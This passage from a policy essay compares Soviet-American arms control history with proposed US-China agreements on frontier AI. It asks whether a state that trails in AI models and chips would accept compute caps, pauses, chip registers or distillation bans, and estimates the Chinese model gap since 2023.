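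Moscow was also more determined to catch up than Washington realised. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office dates the concerted missile build-up from the Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American estimates in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. Washington therefore underrated Moscow's chances of catching up when it offered a freeze. In the previous section's worked example, a trailing state whose chances are underrated rejects terms that the leading state thinks reasonable.

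The Soviet Union made its own offer while it was behind. In 1962 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed that each side keep a small number of missiles while dismantling the rest of its arsenal. American officials guessed from later Soviet statements that the number might be below 100. By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union had 180 ICBMs and the United States had 907, so a limit that low would have required cuts from both, but far larger ones from the United States.

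The Americans refused Moscow's proposal for a common ceiling, partly because they would have lost their nuclear superiority and their foreign bases. Moscow would not discuss exact numbers until Washington accepted the principle, so these talks never became serious. The proposal may have been propaganda, but Moscow did make it while it was behind.

### How the missile talks began

In 1967 Washington dropped its demand for inspectors and proposed talks on limiting all strategic launchers, with each country using its own satellites and other intelligence to check on the other. Kosygin, premier since Khrushchev's fall, agreed in principle to exchange views. But the Soviets did not reply when the American ambassador proposed on 23 March that talks begin in Moscow in April, so inspection had not been the only obstacle.

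Gromyko gave another reason at about this time, accusing the Americans of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. The Soviets also gained from delay, as their ICBM force more than doubled during 1967, from 333 to 701, while the American force grew by only 50.

The war in Vietnam is a rival explanation for when Moscow agreed to arms talks. According to a State Department history, the war's escalation damaged American relations with Khrushchev's successors. In June 1967 Kosygin told Johnson that they should discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first. Moscow agreed to arms talks in July 1968, although the war was still going on, and by the end of that year it had 909 ICBMs, 86% of the American number. But Washington and Hanoi had begun peace talks in Paris in May, so the timing does not prove that near-parity was the cause.

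Some observers gave the parity explanation at the time. In a 1968 commentary, posted online in 2016 as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, the American broadcaster Bill Downs argued that the Soviet general staff would never have accepted either the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the coming arms talks without being sure of Soviet strength. According to an American estimate from the late 1960s in the National Security Archive, the Soviet sense of inferiority must also have declined, and Moscow was expected to match the American number of ICBMs within a year. Downs's argument is more persuasive about the talks than about the treaty, which placed no limit on the Soviet arsenal.

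The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, made up of a treaty on missile defence and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. According to a briefing paper in NATO's files, the Interim Agreement capped ICBMs at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and set baselines of 656 and 740 submarine missiles.

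It is hard to say what the Interim Agreement stopped Moscow from doing. The ceilings included launchers that were still under construction, and the Soviet ICBM force never grew beyond 1,587. Its growth had also slowed before the signing, with Moscow adding about 300 missiles in 1970 and 150 in 1971.

The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the Soviet Union was still behind. The United States had started to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* describes how President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gambled on these weapons to restore American superiority.

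In 1970 the Americans, who had already tested missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, proposed to ban both testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviets, who had not tested any, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. Although Moscow had parity in ICBMs, it refused a limit that would have kept it behind in multiple-warhead missiles, as the weak form of the hypothesis would predict. By 1980 it had almost three times as many warheads as in 1972.

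### Missile defence

In early 1967 the Soviet Union was ahead in deploying anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. The United States was still deciding whether to build any and wanted to prevent a race. Kosygin resisted, telling Prime Minister Harold Wilson's government in London that February that preferring offensive weapons because they cost less was "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

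Kosygin met Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin said offensive weapons caused much more tension than ABMs, and that he would agree only to consider both together.

ACDA's account suggests that Kosygin did not understand how defences could provoke the other side into building more missiles, but he had said in London that he fully understood the argument. More likely, he did not want to give up a Soviet lead in ABMs while the Americans kept theirs in offensive missiles.

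In September 1967 Washington announced a missile defence system of its own, which it presented as protection against China. Soviet leaders now had reason to fear that better radars and computers would make the American system superior to theirs. By December 1970 their negotiators were proposing a treaty on missile defence alone. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, which ruled out a defence of the whole country. Moscow, expecting to fall behind, had accepted a low common limit that would also restrict its own efforts to catch up.

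Moscow also tried to limit space-based defences in the 1980s, when it trailed in the technology needed for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. In October 1985 it offered to cut strategic nuclear forces by half if Washington halted the programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986). FAS counts about 10,000 Soviet strategic warheads that year, so Moscow was offering to give up several thousand. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) interprets the Soviet concept of "strategic stability" in this period as an attempt to constrain Reagan's nuclear build-up. These cases fit the view that a trailing state wants limits to stop the leader, which is how Dodge and Hochberg see China.

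If defenders of the parity hypothesis argue that the Soviet Union was no longer behind in 1972 or 1985 because it had as many launchers as the United States, they turn the hypothesis into a claim about overall military strength. Evidence about AI alone would then not be enough to apply it to China.

### What to look for in China's case

A fair comparison has to specify what China is behind in and whether a proposed limit would affect that area. China could reach parity in training compute, model quality and chipmaking at different times, as Moscow did in launchers and warheads. The comparison also has to distinguish a freeze from a common ceiling, since Moscow rejected the first and proposed the second in the same years. Chinese requests for limits on American companies are evidence too, even if China would give up little in return.

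The United States was the leading state in 1965, but the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban on larger underground tests, partly because it would have stopped the country from catching up in large weapons while the Soviet Union caught up in small ones. If the leader also refuses limits wherever it is behind, a Chinese refusal would not show that China is unusually hostile to arms control.

Finally, Moscow can be said to have refused a proposal only if it was offered one. In May 1966 ACDA sent Johnson a draft letter to Kosygin proposing an 18-month halt in building new launchers for ABMs and land-based strategic missiles. The halt required no inspectors, so it would have been a good test of whether inspection was the real obstacle. The White House meeting to discuss the letter never took place, and Moscow never had a chance to refuse the proposal.

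## When a limit on AI binds a country that is behind

The legal form of a commitment is a poor guide to whether it constrains a country. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing a treaty, and later signed a missile agreement whose ceiling on land-based missiles it never reached. None of China's international commitments on frontier AI is a treaty, but they could still constrain what it does.

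### What the state would otherwise have done

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties and concluded that punishing violations hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors compare this record to that of a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties they sign. SALT II, for example, left the superpowers room to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%.

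A limit is binding, as the term is used here, if it has some depth for a state, meaning that it requires the state to change what it would otherwise do. The same text can differ in depth from one country to another. The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 levels, and Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that Russia's emissions had already collapsed with the Soviet economy. In talks on acid rain, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed. A leading state in AI could similarly propose that everyone run the safety tests its own companies already run.

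*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal force from its substance and from the arrangements for monitoring it. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was legally binding, but it codified nuclear cuts that the American and Russian presidents had already announced. The committee behind the Basel banking accords says its conclusions were never meant to have legal force, yet governments have written them into their banking rules.

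Whether a limit is verified is separate from whether it binds, but a limit that nobody thinks is worth checking probably requires little. Downs and his co-authors argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In their hypothetical tariff example, two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

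The cost of complying with a limit does not determine whether it binds. A promise to stop copying a rival's models might set the country's own companies back by months, even though it would cost almost nothing to carry out. A government could also spend heavily on audits without delaying any training runs.

A counterfactual can only be estimated, and Downs and his co-authors suggest basing the estimate on either the situation at the time of signing or the trend before it. In AI, these can give opposite answers. A cap at twice a country's current training compute doesn't constrain what it does today, but if its training compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach the cap in six months. The trend is the better guide, although a government that wants credit for restraint has an incentive to exaggerate its earlier plans.

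### A freeze and a common ceiling

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the leading state trains its largest model with 10²⁷ operations and the trailing state with 10²⁶, and that each figure grows fourfold a year. With no limit, the trailing state reaches any given level later than the leader by

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months. Here is where the two states stand after that time:

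| | Leading state | Trailing state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10 to 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 to 1 |
| Common ceiling at 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 1 to 1 |

The trailing state should welcome the ceiling but refuse the freeze. The table doesn't fully show why it should refuse, since the ratio is the same under a freeze as with no limit. But a freeze would stop the trailing state from growing faster than the leader. Without a freeze, it would catch up in about 5.7 years if it grew sixfold a year against the leader's fourfold. A freeze would also keep it from using larger models in its own economy.

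A limit can also slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, so the proposal comes from a leading company in the leading state. If both states in the example slowed from fourfold to twofold growth, the ratio would stay at ten to one and the trailing state's delay would double to 3.3 years. If only the leader slowed, the trailing state would catch up in 3.3 years. Slowing everyone therefore preserves the gap much as a freeze does, while slowing only the most advanced models works more like a ceiling.

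*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute for everyone, two at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The two lower caps would immediately stop both states in the example.

The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its draft agreement between the United States, China and other countries would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so under the agreement China could not train another model on that scale.

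Scher and his co-authors say that their agreement would give up the American lead. The lead may last a while, though, because people could keep using existing AI. A country that had already trained a model with 10²⁷ operations could keep it, while a country without one could not train one. Until those models became obsolete, a low ceiling on new training would work rather like a freeze.

Capability also depends on training methods, which developers keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations next year should be more capable than one trained with the same number today. If only compute were frozen, a state that was behind could find methods ten times as efficient and catch up without breaking any rule, as long as the leader didn't adopt them too. Scher and his co-authors would therefore restrict some AI research as well.

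### Nine kinds of limit compared

The table applies the same questions to the limits that governments and researchers discuss most.

| Limit | Whom it stops first | Inspection needed | Does it touch chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Any state that would have automated launch decisions | Access to military command systems, if anyone wanted proof | No |
| Incident warnings | Nobody | None | No |
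| Shared testing methods | Nobody | None | No |
| Mandatory testing before release | Whichever state's companies do not already test | Access to unreleased models | No |
| Compute cap | The leader if the cap is high, both if it is low | Chip counts, site visits and checks on training runs | Yes |
| Pause at the frontier | The leader if a capability level triggers it, both if everyone stops at once | Much the same as for a compute cap, plus checks on research | Yes, on how developers use them |
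| Chip registration or location checks | Nobody directly, but it exposes holders of smuggled chips | Sales records, location signals and site visits | Yes |
| Ban on copying a rival's model outputs | The trailing state | Records of who queried which model | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | The leader, unless a low compute cap enforces it | Much the same as for a compute cap, plus checks on research | Only if a compute cap enforces it |

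Agreements on human control, warnings and shared tests would not stop a trailing state from buying chips or training models, but a promise of human control could still restrain a military that meant to automate its decisions. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work.

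Sharing incident warnings may place more demands on the country that is ahead. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposed channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, and the country with the most capable models is likely to have more of these incidents to report. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

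Shared testing methods could even help a trailing state a little, if the tests teach its engineers something about building models. Singer (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026) wants the two countries to compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. He would have them withhold the methods these teams use to extract sensitive data, and the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. In Gan's model of a pause, safety research has no effect on how fast the follower catches up. If both countries match each other's safety research and can verify it, the agreement in the model is sustainable for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

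The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September talks. It suggested five results: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Despite the paper's title, China could have accepted all five without cancelling a training run. The definition might have mattered later, since the think tank wanted it to identify threats that would require both countries to slow down. American companies would probably have been the first to build AI that posed such a threat.

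A joint rule requiring testing before release would change more for Chinese developers than for American ones, even if both had to pass the same tests. The US government already holds back some American models but exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the Center for American Progress, the government has used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

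Neither country is ready to run such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American government's new evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models. A testing rule would be a fairly light burden on a country trying to catch up, because a company could start training its next model while the last one waited for approval. The company's losses would come mostly from missed sales and from any models that failed testing.

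**Compute caps.** Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Inspectors can check what chips are doing at declared sites, but someone also has to find the undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that smaller ones look too much like ordinary buildings. They can't rule out that satellites would miss a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were trying to hide it.

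How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to train a model using 10²⁷ operations, less than ten months for 10²⁶, and about three days for 10²⁴. This explains why Scher and his co-authors would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, since 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴. High caps are therefore easier to verify, and they require less of the trailing state. A low cap would require China to open even small computing sites to inspection, which it might refuse for reasons unrelated to being behind.

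*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, doubts that anyone could verify a limit on AI, arguing that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, which inspectors could measure. It is right that nobody can tell a model's capability from its size, but it is too pessimistic about verifying limits on large clusters of chips. The paper also warns that enforceable limits on American companies would help other countries catch up or overtake them. A high common ceiling would have that effect, so a leading state may be the one to refuse it.

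In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The statement doesn't specify a limit, so it could lead to a freeze or a ceiling. In September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying China wouldn't pause, according to the Center for American Progress.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Each country would audit the other's chips, and *Introducing Plan A* puts the share of chips under observation at 98.5% or more. The pause would set a common ceiling for any country still below that level in 2035.

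A pause in training would not necessarily stop anyone from building data centres. In Gan's main example, the follower's growing stock of chips cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7 over the first two years of a pause. A trailing state could therefore spend a pause preparing to catch up faster, unless the agreement also limited chips.

A chip register could slow China's catch-up even though it does not forbid anyone to train AI models. It could reveal smuggled chips and the companies that supplied them, which would help the United States enforce its export controls. China could therefore reasonably treat a register as a threat even if the United States had to register its own chips on the same terms. China would give up much less by accepting a register that American officials could not use for export enforcement.

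**Copying.** Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A ban would apply to both China and the United States but constrain only the country that is behind, because it has stronger models to copy. According to the Center for American Progress, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Anthropic had warned in May that distillation, overseas computing power and gaps in the export controls could together bring Chinese developers within a few months of American models, according to Fudan University's summary. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because other companies may be copying its models.

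In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. A ban on copying outputs could therefore matter more than chip limits, but it would stop only part of the spread, because knowledge also moves through published papers and people who change jobs. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American development would slow China's too, because Chinese progress builds largely on American progress.

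**Superintelligence.** A ban on superintelligence may forbid something that the Chinese government is not trying to build, even though it sounds like the most demanding limit in the table. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chinese companies may be more ambitious. If Chan is right about the government's aims, a ban on superintelligence itself would change little for it, but the version drafted by Scher and his co-authors would stop training runs of a size that Chinese companies have already carried out.

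An agreement could also place almost no restrictions on the country that is behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI able to do most remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments agree to monitor mainly the United States, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China signing that agreement would not count against the parity hypothesis.

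### A ceiling that reaches the trailing state next year

A ceiling of 4 × 10²⁶ operations would be harder to classify. In the worked example, the leader would have to make its next training run smaller than its last. The trailing state, at 10²⁶, would be unaffected for a year and would then have to stop making its runs larger.

Whether the ceiling limits the trailing state's catch-up depends on whether the leader may keep its 10²⁷ model. If the leader has to retire it, the trailing state catches up within the year, and the ceiling then limits both equally. If the leader keeps it, the trailing state has to stop at a model trained on 40% as much compute, which locks in a gap, though a smaller one than at the start.

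The length of the agreement matters too. A one-year ceiling would never bind the trailing state. By the end of a five-year ceiling, that state would be training with about 1/256 of the compute it would otherwise have used. This is a large sacrifice, but its rival would be giving up ten times as much. A government that wanted only to catch up might accept it, but one that expected to overtake its rival might not.

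Koopmanschap and Barten argue that regulators must lower ceilings as better methods reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If a ceiling started at 10²⁷ and halved each year, the trailing state would reach it after about 13 months, instead of 20 with a fixed ceiling. It would then have to scale back its training every year, along with the leader.

The trailing state may also leave once the ceiling starts to constrain it. R Street's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around the limits. Agreeing to such a ceiling while behind is therefore weak evidence that a state will accept restraint. The evidence would be stronger if the state had the chips for a training run above the ceiling, could withdraw with few consequences, and still didn't start the run.

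### Scoring China's commitments

The scoring rule compares what China can do about chips, training and copying while keeping a commitment with what it would probably have done without one. The comparison runs until the commitment ends or China catches up, whichever comes first. The Soviet cases show how the scores work.

| Score | Test | Soviet case | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | China can keep the commitment without changing how it catches up | The hotline of 1963 | Incident warnings |
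| Some effect | Every route to parity stays open, but at least one becomes slower, costlier or riskier | The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal | A chip register that exposes smuggling |
| Direct effect | At least one route to parity closes | Johnson's proposed missile freeze of 1964 | A freeze on training compute, or an enforced ban on distillation |

A common ceiling at or above the leader's level counts as "no effect", even if it later stops China from overtaking. A rule that repeats existing Chinese law also counts as "no effect", because China would have followed it anyway. A ceiling that stops China short of the leader's best model counts as "direct effect", even if that takes a year.

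The score depends more on China's conduct than on an agreement's wording. A voluntary declaration can earn a high score if it leads a Chinese company to cancel a training run, while even a treaty has no effect if Beijing signs it and then ignores it. Where outsiders don't know what China had planned, the higher score requires some evidence that it gave something up, such as a smaller data centre or a delayed model.

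If China accepted one commitment with a direct effect while it was clearly behind, that would contradict the weak form of the parity hypothesis. A commitment with some effect would be more debatable evidence, as the test ban is in Moscow's case. Either way, the score would have to account for what China received in return. Singer opposes any deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, but if the two governments made one, the chips could speed up China's catch-up by more than the commitments slowed it.

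## How far behind China has been since 2023

China has trailed the United States in frontier AI since 2023, so the first premise is largely correct. But the gap between the two countries' models has changed a great deal, and China is much further behind in chips than in models. In data running to the end of 2025, Epoch AI, an American research group, finds that every model at the frontier came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

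### How test scores become months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an earlier American one, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this: compare the Chinese model with the American model that scored just below it, the one that scored just above it, or a smooth line drawn through the American releases.

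The choice can matter a lot. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and it scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, had scored 135.3, and o1, from December, had scored 142.3. R1 was therefore four months behind the model it beat but only one month behind the model that beat it. The smooth line gives an answer in between. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1's deficit against o1 was worth

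(142.3 − 139.3) / 14 × 12 ≈ 2.6 months

Epoch's margin of error for R1, from 136.9 to 141.2, covers almost four months of progress at that rate, so a difference of a month or two is too small to mean much.

Percentages are harder still to interpret, because many tests have become too easy for the best models, so small percentages can hide large differences. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were about 3% behind after DeepSeek's September release, down from 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March.

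*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The gap was wider on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

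Private tests also guard against models that have seen the questions in training. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. The opening post of the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply points out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, which would make the true gap about six months.

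### The gap at each date

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Date | A leading American model | A leading Chinese model | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (Bletchley) | GPT-4, 125.8 | Yi-34B, 117.3 | About a year |
| May 2024 (Geneva) | GPT-4o, 128.5 | Qwen2-72B, 125.3 (released in June) | 14 months |
| November 2024 (Lima) | o1-preview, 135.3 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.3 | 6 months |
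| January 2025 | o1, 142.3 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 1 to 4 months |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 7 to 8 months |

When governments met at Bletchley, GPT-4 was almost eight months old and China had no model close to it. Yi-34B, released that month, performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose first version dates from November 2022. China was furthest behind during the Geneva talks. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before they began, while Chinese developers were still a few weeks from matching the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

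The gap then closed quickly, but China did not keep moving steadily toward parity after R1. In December 2025 the best Chinese models still scored below OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from government testers. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found GLM-5.2 roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The British government's AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability. It put the same two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for leading open-weight models through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

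Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, led some observers to declare the race level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion of six to twelve months might have collapsed. On one general index, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Kimi K3 did much worse on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that it ranked first for web-design code in a ranking based on human preferences, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert mathematics test, while some American models solved close to 90%. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20. It also completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company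 network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The hacking results matter more to a negotiation about dangerous capabilities than a lead in web design does.

By late November the gap seemed likely to widen. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the launch may be delayed until 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is three to eight months, with the higher figure for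 hard technical work.

### Computing power and chips

McGuire's 2% figure for China's output of AI computing power leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one, which is still large but much smaller than the fifty to one implied by McGuire's figure.

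In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. They multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Huawei plans to improve its chips, connect more of them into single systems and develop better software, but Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

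A country's share of computing power is a poor guide to how good its best model is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 95 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1, yet R1 scored two points higher. DeepSeek had trained R1 to work through problems step by step before answering, which improved its results with much less compute.

Computing power matters more for how widely a country can use a model and how many experiments its companies can run. Parrack argues that it will also increasingly determine the speed of research, as AI systems take over the work of human researchers. In that case, a country that is a few months behind today could still lack the computing power to keep up.

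Chinese developers also depend on American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and government records. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5.

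tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. They would rather know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The distinction matters for the parity hypothesis because a country can follow closely by copying, but copying alone will not put it in front.

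Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks this dependence is overstated. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that American companies also learn from each other's models. China does have a strong research base, but the November delays suggest that its leading companies would be further behind without American chips and model outputs.

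### Why the 2026 estimates conflict

Several of the estimates that seem to contradict each other measure different things.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | McGuire, May 2026 | Models |
| 2 to 3 months | Graylin, spring 2026 | Models |
| About 2% | McGuire, May 2026 | AI computing power that China produces, relative to American firms |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack, October 2026 | AI computing power as a whole |
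| "Many years" | Bessent, November 2026 | China's own chip technology |

According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered so few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own "chip stack", and that they were probably many years behind. Graylin thinks Chinese models are very close, but he also puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best Western ones.

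McGuire and Graylin disagree about how far behind Chinese models are. McGuire's estimate of eight months matches CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is based on tests in several fields. Graylin points out that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the American frontier, cost about a tenth as much and had become very popular. This is good evidence that Chinese models can do much of the same everyday work. But a gap of a few percent can correspond to many months on harder tests, so McGuire's figure is the better guide to the gap at the frontier in spring 2026.

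The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is three to twelve months behind the United States in AI. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report, finds leading Chinese models five to ten percentage points behind American ones on a software engineering test.

### Where China is level or ahead

China leads in open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable such model in the world when it came out. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, a DeepSeek model handled about 85 trillion tokens over 30 days in September and October, more than any other model. American companies also build on Chinese work. Counterpoint Research notes that Thinking Machines, for example, based much of the design of its Inkling model on DeepSeek-V3 and used data generated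 by Kimi K2.5.

China's lead in open-weight models could affect which limits it accepts. A rule against releasing the weights of powerful models would restrict China in an area where it is strong, much as a limit on missile defence would have restricted the Soviet Union in 1967. If China rejected such a rule, the parity hypothesis would not explain why.

China also has advantages outside AI models. According to Graylin, it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Abundant electricity can partly make up for poor chips, because a data centre can run more of them. The United States is strong in funding, with $285.9 billion of private investment in AI, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's AI Index.

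Being months behind the frontier may hardly matter in everyday use. DW describes "good enough" Chinese models as widely deployed in businesses, government services and consumer devices. A factory that already uses a six-month-old model may gain more from AI than one still waiting to adopt the newest.

The military balance is harder to judge. According to the American report that Huxiu translated, Chinese models are good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but high energy use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. Graylin cites reports that American forces used a 20-month-old Claude model to plan recent operations in Iran, partly because approving newer models takes so long. If those reports are right, the delay inside the American military was longer than China's lag in models has ever been on Epoch AI's measure.

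### What people in China believe

Under the parity hypothesis, Chinese leaders' beliefs about the gap matter more than its actual size. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and only two to three months behind since. The gap never reaches two years in Epoch AI's data. If officials shared Zhang's view in 2023 and 2024, they overestimated the gap when they signed the Bletchley Declaration and went to Geneva.

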